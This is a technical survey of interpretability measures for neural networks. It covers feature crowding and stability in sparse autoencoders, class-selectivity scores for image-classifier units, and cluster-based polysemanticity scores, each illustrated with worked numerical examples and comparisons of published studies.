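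In large spaces, the sum and the maximum can disagree about which set of features is more crowded. A dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, a plausible size for an SAE on the small version of GPT-2, has a mean maximum absolute cosine of about 0.15. For ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the figure is only about 0.08, because random directions in a larger space tend to be closer to perpendicular. The second set is less crowded by this measure, but its average fractional dimensionality is less than a billionth, compared with about 1/22 for the first. The maximum measures how badly one other feature can interfere, while the sum measures how much interference would build up if all the features varied independently. In a network where only a few features are present at a time, the maximum may be the more relevant measure.

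Both measures compare features in pairs, and neither shows how the neighbours lie relative to one another. In the earlier example of a feature with ten neighbours at 0.316, the neighbours could be at right angles to one another. The scored feature is then exactly their sum, scaled to length 1, and the eleven features occupy only ten dimensions, so no linear method can recover all of them. If each neighbour instead leans away from the scored feature in a new dimension of its own, the eleven features occupy eleven dimensions. A linear method can then recover every feature exactly if it reads each one along a suitably adjusted direction instead of along *W*ᵢ. *D* is 0.5 in both arrangements, although the second has no superposition by the definition used here.

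Scherlis and colleagues describe an alternative version of capacity that separates the two. It stretches and squeezes the space until the feature directions are spread evenly through it, then takes the squared length of the feature's vector. This gives 0.5 for the feature in ten dimensions and 1 for the one in eleven. They suspected, without checking the mathematics, that this version corresponds to the best possible linear reading, and standard regression algebra confirms it. They left open which version is more useful for realistic networks.

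In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) interpret the standard formula as a signal-to-noise ratio built from pairwise overlaps, and supplement it with a "spectral measure" of how a feature is spread over the layer's independent subspaces. They also distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Unrelated features may share them because they rarely occur together, while the days of the week may share them because their arrangement in a circle is useful to the network, and *D* can be low in either case.

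The names of these measures also cause confusion. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), "mean max cosine" also averages each feature's largest absolute cosine, but with features in a second dictionary trained from a different random seed. A high value is desirable there because it means that training found similar features twice. *Decoding in Geometry* (Yang, Dong and Sui, 2026) uses "embedding-space crowding" for another quantity, calculated during text generation from the probabilities of candidate next tokens and the cosines between those tokens' embeddings.

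### Does crowding predict which features reappear?

Neighbor crowding is the measure that has been tested most directly against an outcome, in this case stability, which is whether a latent reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random seed. SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features, so a researcher who has trained only one would like to know which of its latents to rely on.

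In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and computed a stability score for individual latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some latent there was at least 0.7. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction of the layer's activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

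Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether statistics from a single SAE could predict the result. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents at each input position and set the rest to zero. They trained the SAEs, each with 8,192 latents, on 512-dimensional activations from a middle layer of Pythia-70m. The main experiment used *k* = 64, a billion tokens of training text and three random seeds.

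A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, by the same cosine threshold of 0.7, and as unstable if it had a match in neither. The researchers left out latents with a match in only one, and latents that fired fewer than 100 times on the 1.31 million tokens of test text. They then calculated six statistics for each remaining latent:

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss if removed from the six |
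|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | Mean cosine to the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Rise in reconstruction error when the latent is set to zero | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when the latent is active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder column norm | Length of the latent's incoming weight vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | How often the latent is active | 0.610 | 0.000 |
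| Encoder bias | Constant that shifts the latent's activation threshold | 0.545 | 0.004 |

AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Crowding alone reached 0.816, well above activation frequency, which earlier work had proposed as a sign of consistency. A classifier with all six statistics reached 0.869. Crowding was the best single predictor, but the other five statistics together reached 0.837 without it. In a repeat of the experiment with five seeds and half the training text, the AUROC of crowding alone rose from 0.812 with three of those seeds to 0.857 with all five.

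The latents with the closest neighbours were the most likely to reappear across training runs, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones, reasoning that every training run has to find an isolated direction, while an SAE can divide a crowded region in different ways. The toy models seem to support that expectation, since their most important features each get their own dimension.

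### Checking for an artefact of geometry

Crowding and stability are both computed from cosines between latent directions, so one might predict the other for trivial reasons. For instance, if a dictionary has many latents in one region, a latent there might match a latent in any dictionary of similar density.

To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the dictionary used for comparison, which preserves all the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the original dictionary. No latent then had a match above 0.7, so they labeled the best-matched latents "stable", in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. Density within the two dictionaries therefore cannot explain the result unless the dictionaries also correspond to each other.

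Two SAEs might find the same individual features, or they might only place their latents in the same regions and divide those regions differently. A random rotation destroys both kinds of agreement, so the control does not show which kind the SAEs have.

Lim and colleagues therefore also compared activations. For each stable latent, they correlated its activations on the test text with those of its match in another SAE. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with no more than 0.03 for the second-best match and for the latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary. The correlation was highest in the most crowded tenth of the latents, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When they counted only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5, the six-statistic classifier was about as accurate as before, at 0.872.

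### Why crowded latents might be more stable

Lim and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is that crowded regions hold important concepts, to which every training run devotes many latents, while isolated latents are accidents of the random starting weights. In support, they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that different networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Later work found that much of this convergence disappears after calibration, but that networks still agree about which inputs are close neighbours. Lim and colleagues call the parallel an analogy because their neighbourhoods consist of latents rather than inputs.

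Their own table offers some indirect support, since latents that contribute more to reconstruction are also more likely to be stable, as one would expect if stable latents represent something important. But the study does not test whether crowded regions contain important concepts. Elhage and colleagues suggest another possible reason for crowding. Their toy networks placed correlated features close together when there was no room to keep them at right angles. A crowded latent may therefore belong to a family of features that often occur together, whether or not those features are important.

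The competing explanation draws on the reproducible subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues. If every SAE fills the same region with latents, any latent in that region will be close enough to one in another SAE to count as a match, even if the two represent different features. The activation comparison counts against this, because latents that are merely nearby should not be active on the same tokens, but the matched latents were, especially in crowded regions. Lim and colleagues conclude that the match usually recovers the same feature. They add that two latents can respond to the same inputs but affect the model's output differently, and that testing for this would require interventions.

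Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that crowding can have the opposite effect. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Every SAE found the plane but divided it differently. If the 20 directions are spread evenly around the plane, their mean cosine to their ten nearest neighbours is 0.53, compared with about 0.3 for random directions in 32 dimensions. The more crowded features were less stable, as Lim and colleagues had originally expected.

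The two results may be compatible, because neighbor crowding does not show how many dimensions the neighbors occupy. Twenty directions in a plane can be replaced by twenty others that cover it equally well, but a latent whose ten neighbors differ from it along ten different dimensions may be much easier to identify. The unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, as measured by effective rank, but still about 60% of the 768 available, so they need not be close to one another. Reporting neighbor crowding together with the dimension of each latent's neighborhood would test this explanation, but nobody has yet done so.

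### How far the result extends

The relationship was weaker in GPT-2. Crowding was still the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.698 against 0.637 for mean activation. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m with all six statistics scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing. Its score rose to 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics to their typical values in GPT-2. The main cause of the low score before rescaling was reconstruction contribution, whose values were 142 times as spread out in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m. Crowding is an average of cosines, so it has no units, but its typical value still depends on the size of the dictionary and the number of dimensions. In a dictionary of random directions as large as the one for Pythia-70m, crowding would be about 0.15.

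The study covers only TopK SAEs, and its results depend on the settings. At *k* = 256, only 3.4% of latents were stable, and the six statistics together reached an AUROC of 0.708. Gerasimov and colleagues found that older SAEs, which penalize activity instead of fixing the number of active latents, had almost no unstable latents in the same layer of GPT-2, though their reconstructions were less accurate. Crowding would therefore have little instability to predict in such an SAE. Both groups fed the training data to every SAE in the same order, which probably makes matches more common.

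In Pythia-70m, crowding predicts stability well, and the more crowded latent is the stable one in 82% of pairs. The name could mislead a researcher into treating crowded directions as poorly separated and discarding the most crowded latents as unreliable. Using the score that way would put the stable latent ahead in only 18% of pairs.

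## Scoring a neuron's selectivity from labelled inputs

Unlike crowding measures, selectivity scores require inputs that people have labelled by class. Researchers have used several formulas for selectivity, mostly on image classifiers, and which neurons count as selective often depends on the formula.

### The main scores

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that compares a unit's mean activations. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call it class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS):

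CCMAS = (*μ*_A − *μ*_other) ÷ (*μ*_A + *μ*_other)

Here *μ*_A is the mean activation over the images of class A, the class with the highest mean, and *μ*_other is the mean over all other images. If activations are never negative, the score runs from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. In a convolutional network, a unit is a whole filter, which the network applies at many positions in the image. Morcos and colleagues average the filter's activation over these positions before computing the score.

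Precision is calculated only from the images that activate a unit most, not from mean activations. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues took the top 60 images for each unit and asked people what the critical patches showed. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the unit had a precision of 0.83. They called any unit with a precision above 0.75 an object detector. Later versions use class labels instead of human raters and measure the share of top images that belong to the most common class.

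Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses labels for individual pixels. Its dataset contains 60,000 images in which people marked more than a thousand concepts, including objects, materials and colours. The method finds the pixels where a filter is strongly active and the pixels that show a concept, then divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. A filter counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), exceeds 0.04. The threshold is lenient. If the active area and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, because 8/192 is about 0.042.

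Signal-detection measures treat the unit as a yes-or-no test for a class, with "yes" for every image above some threshold of activation. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the class's images above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it, and specificity is 1 minus that rate. The measures combine into

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Maximum informedness is the highest value for any class at any threshold.

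*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) uses a much stricter criterion, counting a unit as "localist" if its activations for one class do not overlap with its activations for the rest. In small networks that sorted artificial patterns into ten classes, usually up to a tenth of the hidden units met this criterion. Very few did when the output layer had one unit per class, as it normally does in image classifiers. A graded version, recall with perfect precision, is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class does.

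### Five units and their scores

Suppose a dataset has 1,001 classes with 720 images each, so every class has 720,000 images outside it. The table scores five invented units on one class, A, which is lipstick for the second unit and one of the dog breeds for the third. Ties in activation are broken at random when selecting the top 100 images.

| Activations | CCMAS | Class A's share of the top 100 | Informedness | Class A's share of images above the best threshold |
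|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for class A, 10 for 0.31% of other images, 0 for the rest | 0.94 | 0 | 0.997 | 24% |
| 1 for lipstick and for wild boar, 0 for the rest | 0.998 | about 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 1 for each of 100 dog breeds, 0 for the rest | 0.82 | about 0.01 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 1 for a single image of class A, 0 for the rest | 1 | about 0.01 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1 for class A, 0.9 for the rest | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

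For the first unit, the other images have a mean activation of 0.0031 × 10 = 0.031, so CCMAS is 0.969/1.031, or 0.94. But 2,232 of the other images activate the unit ten times as strongly as any image of class A, so none of the top 100 images is from class A. Someone who browsed them would not guess that the unit responds to every image of that class. Informedness is nearly perfect because only 0.31% of the other images are false alarms. Even so, three quarters of the images above the threshold belong to other classes, because the other images outnumber class A by a thousand to one.

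Selectivity is a poor measure of monosemanticity. The lipstick-and-boar unit combines two unrelated things, yet its CCMAS of 0.998 is higher than the 0.82 of the dog unit, which has one clear meaning. CCMAS averages over all the other classes, so a second preferred class among a thousand hardly changes it. With ten classes, the lipstick-and-boar unit would score 0.8, so CCMAS values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

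The last two units are variations on examples that Gale and colleagues constructed. A unit that only one image activates has a CCMAS of 1. But a unit can separate class A perfectly from everything else and still score 0.05, because the other images also activate it strongly. Subtracting 0.9 from every activation would raise its score to 1, even though the next layer could do the same subtraction with its own constant term.

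Each score correctly measures something narrower than whether a unit detects class A. CCMAS measures whether the unit's average activation is well above its average for everything else when the class is present. Precision measures what share of the unit's strongest activations come from the class, which matters most if later layers react mainly to extreme values. Informedness measures how well a single threshold separates the class from the rest when both groups count equally. Of these scores, only Network Dissection's measures whether a filter is active in the part of the image where the concept appears.

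Scores with the same name can measure different things. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) defines a "class selectivity index" that doesn't use mean responses. The index is based on a neuron's *N* top-activating images. If *M* is the smallest number of classes that make up a fixed share of the activation, the index is (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − 1). With 100 images, a neuron whose activation comes equally from lipstick and boars would get 98/99, or 0.99, if the fixed share is more than half. Unlike CCMAS, this index comes with a list of the *M* classes, so readers could see that boars also activate the neuron.

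### The comparison on AlexNet

Gale and colleagues applied these scores to the same units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ran about 1.3 million training images through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (233 in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7).

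No unit was localist. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, about two thirds of those examined, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit fc7.31 had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit in the network, 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from its preferred class, a precision of 0.11. The first unit in the table also has a CCMAS of 0.94, and fc7.31 may respond moderately to one class and more strongly to scattered images from others.

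Across all the units, the scores were only weakly related:

| | CCMAS | Recall at 95% precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CCMAS | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Recall at 95% precision | | | 0.10 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, one score accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the other. All four scores tended to be lower for units whose top 100 images included many different classes, most strongly for precision (−0.68).

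CCMAS also did little to distinguish a unit's best class from the runner-up, with averages of 0.848 and 0.831 in fc7. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", at 14%. One reason is that many images do not activate a unit at all. In one fc6 unit, more than 80% of the activations were zero. The mean for the other classes is then close to zero, so any class that often activates the unit gets a high CCMAS.

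That fc6 unit, fc6.1199, looks like a Monarch butterfly detector if judged by its CCMAS of 0.92 or by the 60 images that activated it most, 59 of which showed a Monarch. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the data, and 72 other Monarch images did not activate the unit at all. The highest recall with perfect precision in the network was only 0.08, for another Monarch unit, fc7.255. For the other 92% of Monarch images, at least one image of something else activated fc7.255 more strongly.

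With a lower threshold, more butterfly images exceed it, but so do far more images of other things. The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of over 99% for this unit at its best threshold. This is the share of images above the threshold that show something other than a Monarch. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of all non-Monarch images that exceed the threshold, and it can be at most 9% when informedness is 0.91. Since 9% of the non-Monarch images is about 65,000, and there are at most 1,241 Monarchs, the share Gale and colleagues report can be very high, but by these counts it is at most about 98%, slightly below their figure.

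Whether this disqualifies the unit depends on how common Monarch butterflies are in the images. If half of the images showed Monarchs, a unit with an informedness of 0.91 would classify about 95% of them correctly. AlexNet also has 4,096 units in each of fc6 and fc7, so a unit that is a poor detector alone can still contribute useful evidence when the next layer combines it with others.

To test whether people could recognise what a unit responds to, the researchers also generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6 had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. When volunteers agreed on an object, it matched the class with the highest CCMAS in only 19% of cases in fc6 and none in conv5.

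### Supposed bus detectors

Gale and colleagues then examined units that earlier work with Network Dissection had classified as bus detectors. The units came from two more recent classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), in versions trained on objects or on scenes. The test set had 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 of buses.

The method had found 49 such units in three networks. For the best unit, 58 of the top 100 images showed a bus. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest overlap score for buses, 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images. Gale and colleagues concluded from these results and those for AlexNet that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that precision, CCMAS and Network Dissection had all misled researchers.

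The bus units count less against Network Dissection than this suggests. Buses made up only 0.3% of the test images, so 58 out of 100 is nearly 200 times the chance level, and all 49 units had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images. ImageNet also gives each picture a single label, so the precision score would count a bus in a street scene labelled "traffic light" as a mistake. Network Dissection could count it correctly because its labels mark pixels. The results still undermine the use of a 0.04 overlap as sufficient evidence that a filter detects buses.

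The disagreement is partly about terminology, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if some threshold catches most images of a class and yields more hits than false alarms. This is far less demanding than the localist criterion, but at their best thresholds, the AlexNet units still produced far more false alarms than hits. Gale and colleagues think such units respond strongly to some unknown feature that is only weakly correlated with a class. If so, a class label can be the wrong description even if the unit responds consistently to one feature.

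### Do networks need selective units?

The choice of score also influenced a dispute about what selective units do. Zhou and colleagues had used precision to argue that object detectors help a network recognise particular objects. Morcos and colleagues, who used CCMAS, found that highly selective units were no more important than others.

They measured a unit's importance by ablation, fixing its activation at zero and recording how much the network's errors increased. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing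 unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive to the removal of units than networks that had learned real patterns. Batch normalisation, a training technique that standardises activations, made networks less sensitive to this removal and lowered their units' selectivity. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network's performance on new data.

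Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit carrying a little information about every class scores low on their index, CCMAS, but may still be useful. They therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever classes are involved. Batch normalization lowered selectivity but raised mutual information, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance, though it was somewhat related to importance in the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

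This check addresses one objection to the result, but it does not settle the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. In AlexNet's fc7, two thirds of the units pass a cutoff of 0.9 on CCMAS, but fewer than one in a hundred pass the same cutoff on precision. An experiment on "selective units" could therefore test largely different units depending on which score it uses to select them.

Ablation also has problems. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Zhou and colleagues later found that removing a selective unit reduces accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single units, but their experiments removing many units suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Removing one unit does little damage if other units carry the same information.

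Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They added the average CCMAS of all hidden units to the quantity that training minimises, multiplied by a coefficient that could either penalise or reward selectivity. They chose CCMAS partly because it is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in each network weight would affect it. Precision depends on which images rank highest, so it cannot be used this way.

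Penalizing selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a moderate penalty reduced the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on test images from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without any penalty. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the index could fall almost to zero while accuracy dropped by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the weakest setting, and stronger rewards eventually lowered it to about 25%.

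A network could respond to the penalty by rotating its class information into directions that do not line up with single units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that would make its coordinates as selective as possible. The highest achievable selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply rotated its selectivity into other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest achievable selectivity hardly changed.

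Leavitt and Morcos repeated their measurements using precision as the selectivity score, and the results mostly agreed with CCMAS. Both scores fell when training penalized selectivity. They diverged in the CIFAR-10 network when training strongly rewarded selectivity, probably because some units responded to very few images. A unit that responds only to ten pictures of cats has a CCMAS of 1. But they calculated precision from the 1,000 images that activated a unit most, and the other 990 would be an arbitrary mixture of classes, so the unit's precision is only 0.11. Such units do not explain the loss of accuracy, which had already reached 5% when most units were still responding to over 80% of the images.

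These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need the class selectivity they usually learn, but much weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons. A network trained with the penalty could replace a unit for one dog breed with a unit for fur, which has one meaning but responds to many classes, or with a unit for an unrelated mixture of classes. Both changes lower CCMAS, so we can't tell from the average index which one occurred.

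### Selectivity scores in current models

Most of this debate concerned image classifiers, whose training classes provide a ready-made set of labels. Language models have no such set, so researchers must choose their own concepts. They have also moved towards scores based on rankings. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a unit's response before the activation function, measured at the final word or word piece, and calculates the ranking's average precision for each concept. Average precision rises from near zero to 1 as sentences with the concept move to the top of the list.

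Unlike CCMAS, a ranking still works when responses are negative. Means of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a CCMAS of 9. Leavitt and Morcos handled negative activations by shifting all values up until the lowest was zero, but the score then depends on the size of the shift, which a single extreme input determines.

Ranking scores differ in how they react to false alarms. For the first unit in the table, the AUROC is 0.997, because a random image of class A almost always ranks above a random image from another class. Average precision is only about 0.24, because 2,232 other images come first. Average precision is more informative if the researcher plans to use the unit to find examples of a rare concept.

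*TopoNets* (2025), which studies vision and language models with a brain-like spatial arrangement of units, uses a *t*-statistic. This statistic divides the difference between the two means by its standard error, so unlike CCMAS, it accounts for how much the responses vary. But *t* also grows with the amount of data. The first unit in the table has a *t* of about 1,480, but with a tenth as many images and the same pattern of responses, it would be about 470.

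*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 metrics for how well a concept describes a unit. It tests whether each metric falls when the concept becomes too narrow or too broad. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve (closely related to average precision) passed both tests. AUROC, the difference between mean activations (the numerator of CCMAS) and the share of top-activating images that show the concept each failed at least one. Gale and colleagues call this share precision, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the concept as a prediction of when the unit is active.

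CCMAS has the same weakness as its numerator. If a unit responds with 1 to all 720 images of class A and with 0 to everything else, deleting half of the class's labels at random lowers CCMAS only from 1 to 0.999, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. This supports Network Dissection's use of IoU, though not its threshold of 0.04. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their checks as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes them may still be unsuitable.

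Current work also has to decide which units to score. *IRIS* (2026) measures orientation selectivity, a unit's preference for one stimulus orientation over others, in vision transformers. It compares several kinds of unit, including neurons and learned dictionary features, but relies mainly on the latter as the closest thing to monosemantic units. The experimenter controls the orientation, so the labels are not in doubt. However, *IRIS* scores each unit at the spatial frequency (the fineness of the pattern) where it looks most selective. Choosing the highest of several values inflates an index even when the responses are random, so the scores are meaningful only when compared with a null baseline.

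*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the largest recent study of selectivity, suggests that a network-wide average can be misleading. It examines language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. It matches two neurons from independently trained models if each is the other's closest counterpart by correlation of activations on the same inputs. The number of these matched neurons, which it calls Rosetta Neurons, grows with the total number of neurons raised to a power of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many matched ones. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

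As models grow, the matched neurons become more selective, while the other neurons increase in number and stay less selective. The average over all neurons could therefore fall even as the most selective group becomes larger and more selective. Some of this selectivity is useful for choosing training data. In one test, the activations of matched neurons identified text from a particular programming domain almost as accurately as the true labels did, and further training on that text worked as well as training on text chosen by the labels.

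## Scoring a neuron from the inputs that activate it most

Unlike selectivity scores, most scores based on a neuron's top-activating inputs need no labels, so they can detect unexpected pairings. For example, *DUNE* (2026) lists a neuron automatically described as "mathematical limits and infinity". The passages that activate it include a formula for a limit, but also the name of a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and a sentence about someone on the US federal no-fly list.

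### From top inputs to a score

Most of these scores follow the same steps:

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Use a second model to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content. For images, the second model is often CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures and can embed text as well.
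3. Group the embeddings into clusters, often with *k*-means, which divides them into *k* clusters so that each input belongs to the cluster with the closest average.
4. Calculate a number from the clusters, such as how many there are or how far apart they lie.

Each step involves choices that can change the score. Even "highest activation" is defined in different ways. Gupta and Kumar rank single positions within images, whereas *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) ranks 512-token text excerpts by the neuron's mean activation. Under the second method, an excerpt where the neuron reaches 10 on one token and 0 on the rest (mean 0.02) ranks below an excerpt where it reaches 1 on 20 tokens and 0 on the rest (mean 0.04).

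### Comparing two clusters of images

The simplest score comes from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They crop each top image to the part that matters for the neuron, embed the crops and divide them into two clusters. The score is

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two clusters' average embeddings

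The score is close to 0 if both clusters show the same thing, because their averages then point in nearly the same direction. It is much higher if the clusters are unrelated.

To compare the score with human judgement, Dreyer and colleagues showed paid online workers the top 20 image patches for neurons from three image classifiers. The workers said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers discarded answers from workers who did badly on control questions, which left 85 of 108 sets. The correlation between the score and the answers was above 0.74. The score also did better than two alternatives, one of which was "clarity", the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a neuron's images.

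That is good evidence that the score reflects what people see in the top images, though the control questions may have slightly inflated the agreement. Those questions used images from the neurons with the highest clarity, so the filter removed workers who disagreed with the second model about which images belong together.

The study could not test how the score handles more than two concepts, because "two" and "three or more" both counted as fully polysemantic. The formula has a problem there. Suppose that images of the same concept have identical embeddings, that images of different concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and that the clustering divides 20 images as evenly as it can without splitting a concept:

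| Top 20 images | Polysemanticity score | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0 | 1 |
| Two concepts, ten images each | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Four concepts, five images each | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Twenty concepts, one image each | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The score rises as the number of concepts goes from one to two, then falls as more are added. With many concepts, each cluster's average is a blend of unrelated images, and two such blends resemble each other. A neuron with a score of 0.29 could therefore have two closely related concepts or twenty unrelated ones. Clarity falls steadily as the number of concepts grows, so it would distinguish these two neurons.

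The two measures can also seem to contradict each other. When Dreyer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish many classes instead of only animals from objects, clarity tended to increase, which suggests cleaner neurons, but so did polysemanticity. A researcher who computed only one measure would have reported just an improvement or just a deterioration.

The score also ignores cluster size. A neuron whose top inputs are ten lipsticks and ten boars gets the same score as one whose top inputs are nineteen lipsticks and one boar, provided the clustering separates the lipsticks from the boars.

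### Using the network's own weights

A second model's embeddings may reflect differences between inputs that don't affect the neuron, or leave out differences that do. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) therefore builds the embedding from the network's own values. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. Foote uses the list of products as the embedding.

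For instance, take a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and two inputs, (2, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 5). The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.86 because both have a large third value, but the neuron's weight on that value is 0. Multiplying each input by the weights, element by element, gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Both products add up to 2, so the two inputs activate the neuron equally but through different weights.

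Foote applied this method to GPT-2 Small and kept merging clusters until the average distance between them (1 minus cosine similarity) exceeded 0.5. Including the neuron's weights in the embeddings reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

Foote suggests several measures of polysemanticity based on these distances: the largest distance between any two examples, the mean distance, the distances within and between clusters, and the number of clusters. They measure different things. A single stray example can determine the largest distance but hardly affects the mean. The number of clusters depends on the threshold. For example, one neuron in the seventh layer has six clusters, but two of them concern numbers of events and might merge if the threshold were slightly higher.

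Even when we use the network's own values, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we rotate the first two coordinates in the example by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0, 0) and the inputs become (1.41, −1.41, 5) and (1.41, 1.41, 5). The neuron's activation is still 2 for both inputs, but both lists of products are now (2, 0, 0). The distance between them has fallen from 1 to 0, so it no longer separates the two behaviours. This would matter less if the coordinates had a special meaning, but the values entering these neurons in GPT-2 don't come directly from an activation function that would single out particular axes.

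Foote also trained a small SAE with a penalty based on a related distance. The penalty applied when an input that activated a latent differed from the inputs that had activated it earlier. Fewer latents were permanently inactive, and Foote reports that the latents became more monosemantic. However, the reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and the share of latents active on a typical input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the penalty.

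### Comparing descriptions instead of inputs

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* adds a step between clustering and scoring, in which a large language model describes each cluster. Its method, PRISM, samples about 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by mean activation and divides them into five clusters. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, and a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

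Five descriptions form ten pairs. If three descriptions concern one concept and the other two concern an unrelated one, four pairs have a similarity of 1 and six have a similarity of 0, so the average is 0.4. The average is also 0.4 if every pair has a similarity of 0.4. The first neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, while the second might respond to five loosely related aspects of one topic. Looking at the ten individual similarities would distinguish these neurons, even though their scores are the same.

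Two neurons that respond to the same two concepts can also have different scores. If the excerpts split four to one between the clusters instead of three to two, six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the average rises to 0.6. The split depends partly on how varied the excerpts for each concept are, which has little to do with how many concepts the neuron responds to.

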